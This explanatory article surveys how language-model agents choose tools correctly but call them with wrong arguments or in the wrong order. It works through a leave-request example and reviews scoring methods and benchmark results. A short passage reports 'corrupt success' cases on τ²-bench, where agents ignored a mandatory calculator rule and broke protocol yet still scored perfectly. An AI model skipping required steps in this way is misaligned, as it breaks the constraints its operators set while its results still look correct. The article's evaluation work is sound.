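# The selection-adherence gap: language-model agents that choose the right tools and use them wrongly

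## What a tool call is and the two ways it goes wrong

A language-model agent is a program that gives a language model a task and a set of functions, called tools, that can look up a record, edit a file, send a message or book a room. The model produces only text, so to act it writes a *tool call*, a structured request that names one tool and supplies values for its inputs. Software outside the model then executes the request. A call can fail because the agent chose the wrong tool, or because it chose the right tool but gave it a wrong value or called it too early or too late. Agents are often better at choosing tools than at using them correctly, and this difference is called the selection-adherence gap.

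### One call from start to finish

Consider an agent that files leave requests for a company's employees. It has four tools.

| Tool | Parameters | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| get_employee | email | employee ID, team, manager |
| get_balance | employee_id, leave_type | days of leave remaining |
| check_conflicts | employee_id, start_date, end_date | teammates away on those dates |
| submit_leave | employee_id, leave_type, start_date, end_date | a request number and the status "submitted" |

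An employee writes that she wants annual leave from Monday 3 August 2026 and will be back at work on Monday 10 August.

Along with her message, the application sends the model each tool's *schema*, a description that gives the tool's name, its purpose, its parameters, their types, and which of them are required. Developers following OpenAI's *function calling* guide write the schema in JSON, a common text format for structured data. A *parameter* is a named input that the tool accepts, such as end_date, and an *argument* is the value the agent gives it in a particular call, such as 2026-08-07. The *context* is all the text the model can see when it writes the next call: the schemas, the application's instructions, the employee's message and the results of earlier calls.

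The model then writes the call the same way it writes anything else. The programmer Ronacher (2026) explains in *Better Models* that the server merges the conversation, the instructions and the tool list into one long prompt with special markers. The model has learned that format in training, so at some point it produces text that the interface treats as a request to run a tool. The model predicts the end date from the context, as it does every other word, and no separate mechanism looks the date up.

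According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a page for developers who build on its Claude models, a tool call contains an identifier, the tool's name and an object holding the arguments. The application inspects and validates the call, runs the matching function and sends back the output, or an error message if the function failed. Anthropic describes this exchange as a loop of round trips, since the model cannot run the developer's code. The loop ends when the model writes an ordinary reply instead of another call. Some tools run on the provider's own servers, and for those the application mostly reads the final answer.

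For the leave request, a good run takes four round trips. The agent calls get_employee with the employee's email address and gets her ID. It calls get_balance, which returns 12 days, and check_conflicts, which returns nobody. Then it calls submit_leave with 3 August as the start and 7 August as the end, gets a request number, and tells her the leave is booked.

Xu's (2026) survey, *AI Agent Systems*, formalizes this loop. At each step the agent collects an observation, retrieves relevant memory, proposes an action, passes it through a validator and executes the result. Execution changes both the environment and the agent's memory, and the next step starts from both, so a mistake that gets past the validator carries into later steps.

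### The wrong tool, the wrong date, the wrong moment

Suppose the employee first asks only whether anyone else on her team is away that week. The agent calls get_balance, sees 12 days and answers that the week looks fine. It has chosen the wrong tool. This error is easy to find afterwards just by comparing the tool names in the log with those the task needed, because check_conflicts is missing.

Now suppose the agent chooses all four tools correctly but writes this as the last call's arguments:

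```
{
  "employee_id": "E-1042",
  "leave_type": "annual",
  "start_date": "2026-08-03",
  "end_date": "2026-08-10"
}
```

The agent copied the 10th from the employee's message into end_date, but she said she would be *back* on the 10th, and end_date means the last day of leave. The date is real, correctly formatted and later than the start date, and her leave balance covers the request, so the system books six working days instead of five and returns "submitted".

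An agent can also get every argument right and still spoil the request by calling submit_leave before check_conflicts. The check then shows that two teammates are away that week, but the manager already has the request. The software neither prevents this nor raises an error, because submit_leave needs no output from check_conflicts. The order matters only because the check is meant to find conflicts before the request is submitted. By contrast, get_employee has to come first because every other tool needs the ID it returns. An agent that skips ahead has to invent an ID, which will probably trigger an error unless it happens to belong to somebody else.

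### Why a success message proves little

When a tool returns "success", it usually means only that the function ran. The validator can't check whether the function did what the user wanted, because it compares the call with the schema, and the schema contains no information about when this employee plans to return.

*Gecko* (2026), which describes a simulated environment for correcting agents' calls, distinguishes syntactic from semantic errors. A syntactic error violates the schema, for instance by omitting a required field or misspelling a parameter name. A semantic error fits the schema but is inappropriate. Leaving out the start date would be a syntactic error, which the application could reject immediately, while writing 10 August instead of 7 August would be a semantic error.

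Ronacher's case is an example of the visible kind of failure. He found that two newer Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes added invented fields when they called the file-editing tool of Pi, a coding agent. The edit itself was usually correct, but Pi rejected the call because of the extra fields and asked the model to try again. In the leave request, by contrast, the call is correctly formed but the action is wrong, so nobody asks for a retry.

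In *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer both by clicking on the screen and by calling tools, between 98 and 100 percent of the tool calls executed. On tools with many parameters, however, none of the 23 find-and-replace calls that used regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) did the right thing, and neither did any of the 16 format conversions. These are small counts on awkward tools and don't indicate a typical failure rate, but they show that calls can almost always execute and still never do the right thing. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on how agents fail, reports that some researchers call such errors "functional hallucination", meaning a plausible but mistaken action rather than the more familiar false statement.

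Automatic measures can miss the same errors as the application. *MCP-Bench* (2025) tests agents on tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside software. Its rule-based measures include whether the tool named in a call exists, whether the arguments have the structure the schema requires, and whether the call ran. The request ending on 10 August would pass all three checks.

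Even inspecting the final outcome can miss the error. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that had to set a support ticket's priority according to the number of characters in some text files. It found the two files but ran the counting command on the name of their folder, so it never obtained the counts. It still set the priority to 2, which was correct because the files held 20 and 18 characters and the threshold was more than 20. Anyone who looked only at the ticket would have passed the agent. The leave agent can be lucky in the same way if it submits first and the check then finds no conflict.

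### Defining the gap

*Selection* means choosing which tools to call, and is scored only on the tools' names. *Adherence* means calling the chosen tools with correct arguments and in a workable order. The selection-adherence gap is an agent's selection score minus its adherence score. If an agent names the right tools in 90 out of 100 tasks and gets the arguments and order right in 60 of those 90, the gap is 30 points.

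"Selection-adherence gap" is a descriptive name, not a standard term. The closest formal counterpart is in *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), a paper on agents that learn from their past successes and failures. Its agents must search for tools before they can call them, and the paper scores three stages. Discovery recall is the share of required tools that the agent's searches found, and selection recall is the share of required tools that it then called. Usage recall is the share of required calls that it matched with the right parameters. Selection recall minus usage recall approximates the gap, though neither definition includes the order of calls.

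Papers use "adherence" to mean quite different things. In *One Step at a Time* (2026), a run counts towards "process adherence" if the agent called at least half of the expected tools, in any order and with any arguments. By the definitions above, that is a lenient measure of selection. *AgentEscapeBench* (2026) uses the word more narrowly than the definition above, for whether the agent gave a tool the real outputs of earlier calls rather than values it had guessed. *Beyond IVR* (2026), a benchmark for customer-support agents, comes closest to that definition. It compares both the sequence of calls and the parameter values with what the company's procedure prescribes. An agent that submits a leave request before checking for conflicts would adhere perfectly by the measure in *One Step at a Time* and score zero in *Beyond IVR*.

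The distinction is older than these labels. *ReflecTool* (2024), on clinical agents, separated choosing an inappropriate tool from choosing the correct one but giving it poor parameters. In its example, two agents called the same medical search tool, but one got nothing useful back because its query was bad. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, distinguishes "tool selection hallucinations" from "tool calling hallucinations". *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) sorts errors into selection, where an agent invents, omits or adds tools, and invocation, where it gets parameters wrong, leaves them out or adds extra ones. Most of these pairs separate tool choice from arguments, with the order of calls scored separately or not at all.

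Two related distinctions are easy to confuse with this one. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) tests whether a model calls a tool when it needs one and refrains when it does not, a decision that comes before selecting a tool. On arithmetic questions, the models made the wrong decision in 26.5 to 54 percent of cases. *Screenshots or Tools?* separates an agent's willingness to use tools from its competence with them, a distinction that matters mainly for what training can change.

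Adherence can be harder than selection. *Agent Seer* (2026), which scores the parts of tool use separately on scenarios generated from tool specifications, found the selection correct on 77 percent of records but the arguments fully correct on only 42 percent. *Diagnosing Failure Modes in MCP Tool-Using Agents* almost entirely removed the selection problem by restricting five agents to the correct tools on 427 tasks, and performance improved only modestly.

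*AgentFlux* (2025), by contrast, found that selection was the bottleneck for models small enough to run on a user's own device. It split each step into two requests, one for the tool's name and one for its arguments. When a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, chose the tool and the small model still wrote the arguments, the paper's overall score rose from 16 to 60.8 percent. The results are compatible because they concern different models, and a large gap is possible only when an agent chooses its tools reasonably well.

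### From single calls to whole trajectories

Early evaluations mostly did not score choosing a tool and using it correctly as separate skills, so researchers could not see the gap between them. Gorilla, in 2023, and later ToolLLM tested whether a model could pick the right API (a published interface through which one program calls another) from a large collection. The collections held as many as 16,464 APIs, according to *The Compliance Gap* (2026). The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard then became the usual benchmark for the accuracy of individual calls, including their arguments.

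*Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single pass-or-fail mark per call often hides where the failure occurred. T-Eval had already addressed this problem in 2024 by breaking tool use into intermediate steps and scoring each one.

Other benchmarks test whole tasks. ToolSandbox, also from 2024, puts agents into 1,032 conversational scenarios in which earlier actions change what later ones can do. τ-bench, from the same year, has the agent talk to a user under a company's policies and checks the final state of the database. A test of this kind would catch the leave request that ends on 10 August, because the wrong date is in the database, but it would miss the lucky support ticket. A developer also can't tell from a failed task alone whether the agent chose the wrong tool or misused the right one.

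*TRAJECT-Bench* (2025) combines the two lines of work. It scores both the final answer and the agent's *trajectory*, the full list of calls it made, which it compares with a *reference trajectory*, the list the benchmark counts as correct. It checks whether the required tools appear in the right order and whether their inputs have the right format and values. For the leave agent, the reference would be the four calls of the good run, ending with 7 August. The comparison would show the wrong date and the premature submission as separate errors, and an agent that made both would still get full marks for its choice of tools.

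## How selection, arguments and order are scored

An evaluator with a reference trajectory can score the same run in many ways, and the size of the selection-adherence gap depends on the scoring method. Suppose the leave agent makes both of its mistakes in one run. It calls all four tools, but it writes 10 August instead of 7 August in both calls that take an end date, and it submits the request before checking for conflicts.

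| Call, in the order the agent made it | Values supplied | Wrong values |
|---|---|---|
| get_employee | 1 | 0 |
| get_balance | 2 | 0 |
| submit_leave | 4 | 1 |
| check_conflicts | 3 | 1 |

### Scoring the choice of tools

*Tool recall* is the share of a task's required tools that the agent called at least once. *Precision* is the share of the agent's calls that the task required, and F1 combines the two.

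recall = needed tools that the agent called ÷ all tools the task needs

precision = calls that the task needed ÷ all calls the agent made

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The leave run scores 4/4 on both recall and precision, so its F1 is 1. Precision matters because an agent can reach perfect recall by calling every tool. If the employee had asked only whether a teammate was away, the task would have needed just get_employee and check_conflicts. An agent that called all four tools would have a recall of 2/2, a precision of 2/4 and an F1 of 0.67. It would also have filed a leave request the employee hadn't asked for.

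These measure selection only if they ignore the arguments. *Agent WARPP* (Mazzolenis and Zhang, 2025), which describes a system for customer-service workflows in banking, air travel and hospitals, computes all three on calls stripped of their parameters. Google Cloud's developer documentation page *Evaluate Gen AI agents* includes sample code for name-only recall. The function takes a list of required tools and returns the share that appear in the run.

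Other papers define recall more strictly. *M³-Bench* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark whose tasks combine images with tools, turns each call, including its arguments, into a line of text. An encoder converts each line into a list of numbers, so that lines with similar meanings get similar numbers. The benchmark then pairs the agent's calls one to one with reference calls to the same tool, choosing the pairing with the greatest overall similarity and discarding pairs below a threshold. Recall is the share of reference calls that remain paired, and precision is the share of the agent's calls that do. An agent that picks the right tool but gives it wildly wrong arguments therefore loses recall, so using this recall as the selection score would understate the gap.

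*ARCHER* (2026), which studies small models that call a calculator, is stricter and counts a call only if its quantities, operation and position in the trajectory all match the reference. The leave run would have a recall of 2/4 by that rule, because the last two calls are in the wrong position and have the wrong date. It would probably have 4/4 under M³-Bench's rule, since the wrong date changes only two characters in each line.

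Metrics also differ in how they count repeated calls. If the agent called get_employee twice, one-to-one pairing would leave the second call unmatched and give a precision of 4/5. Google Cloud checks only whether each of the agent's calls appears in the reference, so the repeat would count and precision would be 5/5. *ToolLIFT* (2026), which trains agents to plan sequences of calls, computes F1 over sets of tool names, so repeats have no effect.

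### Scoring the arguments

An evaluator can count correct arguments by value, by call or by task. Tool-selection recall in the leave run is 100 percent, so the gap between the selection and argument scores depends entirely on which of these units the evaluator uses.

| Unit | Counts as correct if | Leave run | Argument gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | the parameter holds the right value | 8/10 | 20 points |
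| Call | every value in the call is right | 2/4 | 50 points |
| Task | every call in the task is right | 0/1 | 100 points |

Studies score correctness by value, by call or by task. Mazzolenis and Zhang's Parameter Match Percentage is the share of parameters that the agent filled correctly, judged against the reference values for the same tool. Xu counts a call as correct only if its arguments are both valid under the schema and semantically correct. *Dynamic Tool Dependency Retrieval for Lightweight Function Calling* (2025) reports a success rate that counts a task only if the functions, their parameters and the dependencies between steps are all correct.

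Counting by value is the most lenient method because most values are easy. Copying the employee's ID into three calls earns three of the eight points here, while the one hard step, working out the last day of leave, affects only two of the ten values. The score also depends on the averaging method. Pooling all ten values gives 0.80, but averaging the share of correct values in each of the four calls gives 0.85, because get_employee, with its single easy parameter, counts as much as submit_leave.

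Scoring by call can also be more lenient. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, counts a tool call as correct if the tool is right, the arguments are valid and the call comes at the appropriate point, but it allows partial credit for the right tool with wrong arguments. Giving half a point for each such call would raise the leave run's score from 2/4 to 3/4. The extra credit rewards selection, so it shrinks the gap even though the arguments are no better.

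It can also be hard to decide whether a single value is right. An evaluator can compare IDs or dates as strings, but a search query or the text of an email has many acceptable versions, and an exact comparison would reject nearly all of them. M³-Bench therefore measures similarity instead. Its Argument Similarity is the average similarity of the pairs that pass a second, higher threshold. This works poorly for values like dates. An encoder built to capture meaning will probably produce very similar embeddings for two leave requests that end on 7 and 10 August, so an agent that booked an extra day of leave would get nearly full marks.

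The published Argument Similarity figures seem to include a deduction for missed calls, and they are certainly not the share of arguments that each model got right. For every model that Zhou and colleagues tested, the figure is slightly below the model's recall. GPT-5, for example, has an Argument Similarity of 0.583 and a recall of 0.627. The lowest figure is 0.011, which an average over close matches could hardly produce.

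### Separating argument skill from tool choice

If an agent calls the wrong tool, its arguments can't match the reference either, so one bad choice lowers both the selection score and the argument score. Scorers can avoid this by splitting the probability of a correct call into the probability of choosing the right tool and the probability of giving the right arguments once that tool is chosen.

P(correct call) = P(right tool) × P(right arguments, given the right tool)

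*When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (Wang, Su and Xiong, 2026), a study of how speech-recognition errors affect voice agents, reports both tool selection and argument accuracy. Its test includes 540 spoken requests that each need exactly one call. Given perfect transcripts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, chose the right tool for 493 requests (91.3 percent), and its arguments were also right in 441 of those 493 (89.5 percent). Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all 540 requests where both tool and arguments were right, 81.7 percent, which is 9.6 points below the selection rate.

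The second factor is the cleanest measure of argument skill because the gap itself also depends on selection:

gap = P(right tool) × (1 − P(right arguments, given the right tool))

Two agents can handle arguments equally well and still have different gaps. If both get the arguments right in two thirds of the cases where they chose the right tool, an agent that chooses correctly 90 percent of the time has a gap of 30 points, while one that chooses correctly 30 percent of the time has a gap of 10 points. A small gap can therefore mean good arguments or bad selection, and readers need to know how often the arguments are right when the tool is right to tell which.

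Argument scores that cover only the requests for which the agent chose the right tool can be misleading, because these requests are probably easier than the rest. An agent that selects tools poorly may be scored on only the simplest requests and look better at filling in arguments than it is. Evaluators can avoid this by giving every agent the correct tools, as *Diagnosing Failure Modes in MCP Tool-Using Agents* did, so that all the agents fill in arguments for the same calls.

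*ToolLIFT* also considers only the cases where the agent selected the right tools, but it checks only whether each required argument came from the right source, either directly from the context or from the output of an earlier call. An agent that took an employee ID from the conversation when it should have used the output of get_employee would fail this check. The leave agent would pass even though it used the wrong end date, because it was right to take the date from the employee's message.

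### Scoring the order

The simplest order score is *exact match*, which is 1 if the agent's sequence is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. *In-order inclusion* requires every reference call to appear in the right order but permits extra calls in between. *Any-order match* requires only that every reference call appears somewhere in the agent's sequence.

The *longest common subsequence* gives partial credit. It is the longest series of tools that occurs in the same order in both sequences, even if other tools come in between, and the score is its length divided by the length of the reference. For the leave run, the longest such series has three tools (get_employee, get_balance and either of the other two), so the score is 3/4.

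Comparing names alone, these measures rank four versions of the leave run as follows.

| Run | Exact match | In-order inclusion | Any-order match | Longest common subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4/4 |
| Calls get_employee twice | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4/4 |
| Checks conflicts before the balance | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Submits before checking conflicts | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3/4 |

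None of the four measures can distinguish the last two rows, because each treats the reference as a single fixed sequence of calls. Submitting too early is a real mistake, but checking conflicts before the balance is harmless, since each of those calls needs only the employee's ID.

A better reference records which calls depend on which. M³-Bench groups calls that don't depend on one another into a single step. Its Order Consistency score covers every pair of matched calls that fall in different steps in both the reference and the agent's run. The score is 1 minus the share of those pairs that the agent put in the wrong order. If the reference puts get_balance and check_conflicts in the same step, the harmless swap scores 1. The early submission reverses one of the five remaining pairs, so it scores 0.8.

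The benchmark has two further measures of structure. Step Coherence falls when an agent uses several steps for calls it could have made in one, so even a leave agent that made every call correctly would lose points for checking the balance and the conflicts in separate steps. It therefore measures efficiency more than correctness. Merge Purity falls when an agent combines calls from different reference steps into one, for instance by sending check_conflicts and submit_leave together without waiting for the result of the first. Zhou and colleagues weight all three structural scores by recall, because otherwise a weak agent that matched only two or three easy calls could get a perfect score for their order.

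Order can also affect selection scores. Xu defines tool selection accuracy as the share of steps where the agent calls the correct tool for that step. If the reference supplies the correct tool for each position, the leave agent is right at the first two steps and wrong at the last two, so it scores 50 percent for selection even though it called every tool it needed.

Developer software usually lets the user choose the measure. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) offers exact, in-order and any-order matching, according to its *Evaluation Criteria* documentation. The default is exact matching, which gives a zero for any deviation in name, arguments or order. The documentation recommends any-order matching when order makes no difference, such as when an agent issues five search queries. The measures can give very different scores for the same runs. On the hardest workflow in Mazzolenis and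 Zhang's tests, a hospital payment, agents working from the full instructions averaged 93 percent on the longest common subsequence, but only 16 percent of their runs matched the reference exactly. Their exact match also covers handovers between agents, which makes it stricter.

### How small error rates add up

A task usually succeeds only if all of its calls are right, so small error rates per call become large ones per task. If each call is correct with probability *p* and errors are independent, the probability that all *n* calls are correct is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

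P(all calls correct) = pⁿ

| Accuracy per call | 4 calls | 10 calls | 20 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

A four-point difference in accuracy per call thus becomes a 30-point difference over ten calls. The same arithmetic applies to the values within a call. If those errors are also independent, an agent that gets 95 percent of values right will fill in all four parameters of a tool correctly only 81 percent of the time.

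An agent's errors are often not independent. The leave agent's two wrong dates come from one misreading, so the second error was almost certain once the first had occurred. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks of ten calls each and gets 95 percent of the calls right, making 50 errors. If the errors are independent, about 40 tasks fail. If they all fall in the same five tasks, only five fail, and if each falls in a different task, 50 fail. The accuracy per call is the same in all three cases, so nobody can calculate the task success rate from it without knowing how the errors cluster. Errors cluster partly because some cause further errors, which a later section covers.

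The formula also assumes that every error is fatal, but an agent can retry a call that the software rejects. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) replay each run call by call and record the position of the first call that can't execute, which they call first-error depth. Their survival curve shows the share of all runs that reached call *k* without an invalid one. If errors were independent and all runs had the same length, the curve would follow pᵏ. They also report a recovery rate, the share of runs that succeeded despite an invalid call. For a single run, their normalized score is the share of calls before the first invalid one, so a ten-call run that first fails at its eighth call scores 0.7.

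### Four ways of checking a call

To use any of these formulas, evaluators must first decide whether a call was right. They do this by matching the call against a reference, executing it, inspecting the final state of the system, or asking a language model to judge.

| Check | Wrong end date | Early submission | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match against a reference | Caught | Caught, if order counts | Rejects valid alternatives |
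| Execute the call | Missed | Missed | Accepts any call that runs |
| Inspect the final state | Caught | Missed, if nobody else is away | Ignores how the agent got there |
| Ask a model | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge | Overlooks details in long runs |

**Matching against a reference** is the only one of the four methods that gives separate scores for selection, arguments and order by simple counting. Its weakness is that many tasks have more than one good solution. *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own selection score, which checks whether each expected tool name appears in the run. An agent that finds a correct solution with fewer calls gets a lower selection score, even though the paper counts its answer as valid and its route as more efficient.

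The reference can also go out of date within a single experiment. In Mazzolenis and Zhang's tests, tool results varied between runs and the right next step depended on them, so the researchers had to generate a new reference for every combination of model and system design. In M³-Bench, the reference starts as one model's run of the task. A second model removes failed and redundant calls and merges those that could run together, and people check the result. An agent with a different but equally sensible plan loses points because its plan doesn't resemble the first model's.

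**Executing the call** needs no reference and accepts any route that works. M³-Bench replays each agent's calls and sorts them into five outcomes: the format is illegal, the tool doesn't exist, the arguments are invalid, the tool runs but can't find the requested item, or the tool runs normally. The first three count as failures, but the fourth counts as a success, so a well-formed call that looked up a nonexistent employee would be scored as successful.

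Besides checking the schema, Rezaeian and colleagues count a call as executable only if any explicit preconditions hold and any values it takes from earlier calls exist and have the right type. This test catches an agent that skips get_employee and uses an ID it doesn't have. But it accepts the entire leave run and misses most other semantic errors, the kind of error that matters most for the selection-adherence gap.

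**Inspecting the final state** catches the wrong date. It scores only the result, however well formed the call or unusual the route, which is close to what a user cares about. But it can't check a task that changes nothing. If the employee only wants to know who is away, the database looks the same whichever tool the agent calls, so the evaluator has to examine the answer as well.

The more serious problem is what *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls "corrupt success", where the agent reaches the correct final state while violating a mandatory constraint. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked for such cases in runs with a perfect score on τ²-bench. This successor to τ-bench checks the final database and the agent's final message. In 11 instances, agents skipped a calculator that the rules required and did the arithmetic in their own text. One correctly wrote that $248 and $259 make $507,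 so its score did not suffer. In 449 instances, the agent broke the system's protocol by writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, a breach of form that few users would mind.

Scoring only the final state also hides recovery from errors. In one of Rezaeian and colleagues' tests on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, an agent that used GPT-5.4 and followed an unchecked plan reached the right final state in 94 percent of tasks, but only 47 percent of its runs were executable throughout. Nearly nine in ten of the runs with an invalid call must therefore have still reached the right state. Invalid calls hardly matter when a tool only reads data, but when it makes payments, an evaluator would want to know about every call the agent made.

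**Asking a model to judge** can in principle catch everything, including the wrong end date. *Agent Seer* relies on this method. *Agent Seer*'s judge gives marks from 0 to 10, which the paper rescales to between 0 and 1, on four dimensions:

- usage, meaning whether the task needed a tool at all
- selection, the average of three marks for whether the tools were correct, specific enough and complete
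- ordering, the average of three marks for logical sequence, dependencies and efficiency, left out if there was only one call
- arguments, the average of six marks for completeness, parameter names, values, types, formats and relevance

The argument marks depend on one another. Under the judge's instructions, a wrong parameter name or a missing required parameter also reduces the marks for value, type and format to nearly zero. An agent that wrote "end" instead of "end_date" would thus lose at least four of the six marks and get an argument score of about 0.33 at most, even if the date was right. This makes some sense, because a tool can't use a value passed under the wrong name. A seriously wrong value also lowers the marks for type, format and relevance, so the judge may mark down a date's format even when it is correct.

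One mistake can therefore lower the argument score far more in *Agent Seer* than in Agent WARPP, which uses the percentage of correct values, so the two scores are not comparable. The cascade does not affect the share of cases with fully correct arguments, because it starts only after an error. Averaging the four dimensions hides much of the drop in the argument score. A run with perfect marks for usage, selection and ordering and 0.33 for arguments averages 0.83 overall. When *Agent Seer* recalculated its overall results using the lowest of the four dimensions instead of their average, the score fell from 0.911 to 0.781 on the same judgments.

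Zhou and colleagues object that model judges may favour models trained like themselves, reward long explanations, seldom verify arguments, fill in missing evidence from their own knowledge, and leave no record of which call matched which. They still use four judges to decide whether a task was complete, dropping the highest and lowest marks and averaging the other two. In *Agent Seer*, a model from a different company scored the cases again. The two judges gave the same average for tool calling, and their scores for individual cases correlated at 0.79. This agreement is some evidence against favouritism, but it would not reveal mistakes that both judges make.

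Comparing judges with people is a better test. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used runs of a research agent in which human experts had marked 281 errors. One general judge found 54.8 percent of them. Specialized judges, including one for tool selection and another for tool calling, together found 95 percent. That figure doesn't count false alarms, and the judges' agreement with human ratings averaged 73.1 percent. Dividing the work helped, probably because a judge that looks only at tool calls has less to check.

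Evaluators can also combine methods, so that a model judges only the cases that rules can't settle. In *ToolLIFT*, a rule-based checker first accepts every case whose tools and required arguments match the reference, and rejects those with a missing tool or an argument from the wrong kind of source. A model then judges the rest, mostly cases where an argument's value differs from the reference. The model would judge the leave request, and the score would depend on whether it interpreted "back on the 10th" correctly.

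## How large the gap is and how much of it is scoring error

Published measurements of the selection-adherence gap range from below zero to about 35 points. Some of that spread reflects real differences between models and tasks, and much of the rest comes from how each benchmark defines a correct argument. Benchmarks also sometimes fail good runs and pass bad ones. The most informative studies score tool choice and tool use on the same runs, so differences between tasks can't explain the gap between the two scores.

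### Ten models on the same queries

*TRAJECT-Bench* makes this comparison for ten models. It has 1,228 working tools and reports 5,670 queries, although its breakdown by domain adds up to 5,870. The tools come from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for APIs, and cover ten domains such as travel, finance and music. The researchers ran each tool before including it, rewrote vague descriptions and removed duplicates so that each task would have one correct set of calls. They also favoured tools with many parameters, so getting the arguments right is probably harder on this benchmark than in everyday use.

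The *parallel* tasks need several calls, usually between three and ten, that don't depend on one another, such as a flight search and a hotel search for the same trip. In the *sequential* tasks, each call needs something the previous one returned. In one, the model searches for a song, uses the resulting web address to look up the track, and then downloads the lyrics. Every parallel task has a simple and a hard wording. The simple wording more or less states which tools and values to use, while the hard one leaves the model to infer them. For example, one simple query asks for hotels sorted by review score, and the hard version asks for hotels "with good record".

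In the main test, the model receives the tools from the relevant domain and writes the whole list of calls at once. It never sees a result, so when a value depends on an earlier call, it writes a placeholder. The sequential scores therefore measure how well the model plans a chain of calls more than how well it copies values from real results.

Each cell below gives three of the benchmark's scores. The first, *exact match*, is the share of tasks where the model named exactly the reference tools. The second, *inclusion*, is tool recall, the share of reference tools that the model named. The third, *usage*, compares the model's arguments with the reference values.

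| Model | Simple parallel | Hard parallel | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 0.676 / 0.746 / 0.706 | 0.135 / 0.554 / 0.603 | 0.583 / 0.724 / 0.584 |
| Claude 4 | 0.846 / 0.855 / 0.839 | 0.445 / 0.668 / 0.794 | 0.819 / 0.832 / 0.775 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.714 / 0.759 / 0.784 | 0.216 / 0.538 / 0.666 | 0.613 / 0.695 / 0.714 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.851 / 0.854 / 0.835 | 0.442 / 0.652 / 0.785 | 0.807 / 0.821 / 0.809 |
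| GPT-5-mini | 0.817 / 0.825 / 0.819 | 0.155 / 0.589 / 0.626 | 0.693 / 0.715 / 0.692 |
| o4-mini | 0.823 / 0.830 / 0.824 | 0.376 / 0.629 / 0.726 | 0.789 / 0.807 / 0.748 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.652 / 0.667 / 0.715 | 0.174 / 0.559 / 0.671 | 0.538 / 0.619 / 0.694 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.833 / 0.836 / 0.829 | 0.439 / 0.669 / 0.757 | 0.825 / 0.849 / 0.811 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.844 / 0.856 / 0.809 | 0.440 / 0.667 / 0.796 | 0.824 / 0.837 / 0.772 |
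| Kimi K2 | 0.815 / 0.876 / 0.872 | 0.321 / 0.666 / 0.772 | 0.821 / 0.827 / 0.793 |

The gap, measured as inclusion minus usage, is small on the simple parallel queries. Eight of the ten models have a positive gap, but six of those gaps are below 2 points, and the largest is 4.7 (Qwen3-235B). On the sequential tasks, the same eight models have gaps from 1.2 points (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 14 points (Claude 3.7). The other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, score higher on usage than on inclusion in both the simple parallel queries and the sequential tasks. On the hard queries, all ten models score higher on usage than on inclusion, by 3.7 to 13.3 points.

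When a request is indirect, the models score higher on usage than on inclusion. This is more likely due to what the usage score counts than to the models being better at using tools than at choosing them. If usage were the share of all reference calls with correct arguments, it could never exceed inclusion, because a model can't give the right arguments to a tool it never called.

The paper doesn't state the denominator, but another of its experiments supports this explanation. For each hard query, the researchers gave Claude 4 only 20 tools, selected by a search over tool descriptions. The model named 39.7 percent of the reference tools, yet its usage score was 0.672. The score therefore probably covers only the tools that the model chose correctly.

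If so, the formula for separating argument skill from tool choice applies, and the gap is inclusion × (1 − usage). For Claude 4 on the simple parallel queries, the gap is 0.855 × 0.161, or 13.8 points. Subtracting usage from inclusion gave 1.6 points.

| Type of task | Gap by subtraction | Gap if usage covers only correctly chosen tools |
|---|---|---|
| Simple parallel | −4.8 to 4.7 points | 11.2 to 21.9 points |
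| Hard parallel | −13.3 to −3.7 points | 13.6 to 22.0 points |
| Sequential | −7.5 to 14.0 points | 15.7 to 30.1 points |

On this reading, every model has a gap on every type of task. The gap would be even larger if the usage scores count individual values rather than whole calls.

The hard wording mainly makes selection worse. Claude 4's inclusion score is 18.7 points lower than on the simple queries, while its usage score is only 4.5 points lower. The usage drop may understate the effect of the hard wording, because the tools a model still finds in an indirect request are probably those the user described most plainly, and their arguments are probably plain too.

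By contrast, when agents can act one step at a time, they select nearly all the required tools, and most of their remaining errors are in the arguments. When Kimi K2 used its built-in tool-calling interface on the simple queries, inclusion rose from 0.876 to 0.977, but usage rose only from 0.872 to 0.893. If usage again covers only correctly chosen tools, Kimi K2 failed to call 2.3 percent of the required tools and called another 10.5 percent with wrong arguments. Claude 4 also improved with ReAct, a common design in which the agent reasons, calls a tool and reads the result before its next step. With a fresh tool search at each step, it missed 4.9 percent of the tools and called 11.9 percent with wrong arguments.

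The published figures aren't precise enough to support fine comparisons between models. DeepSeek's usage score on the simple queries is 0.829 in one table and 0.729 in another, so its gap, calculated by subtraction, is either 0.7 or 10.7 points. All ten models date from 2025, and newer models have since overtaken them.

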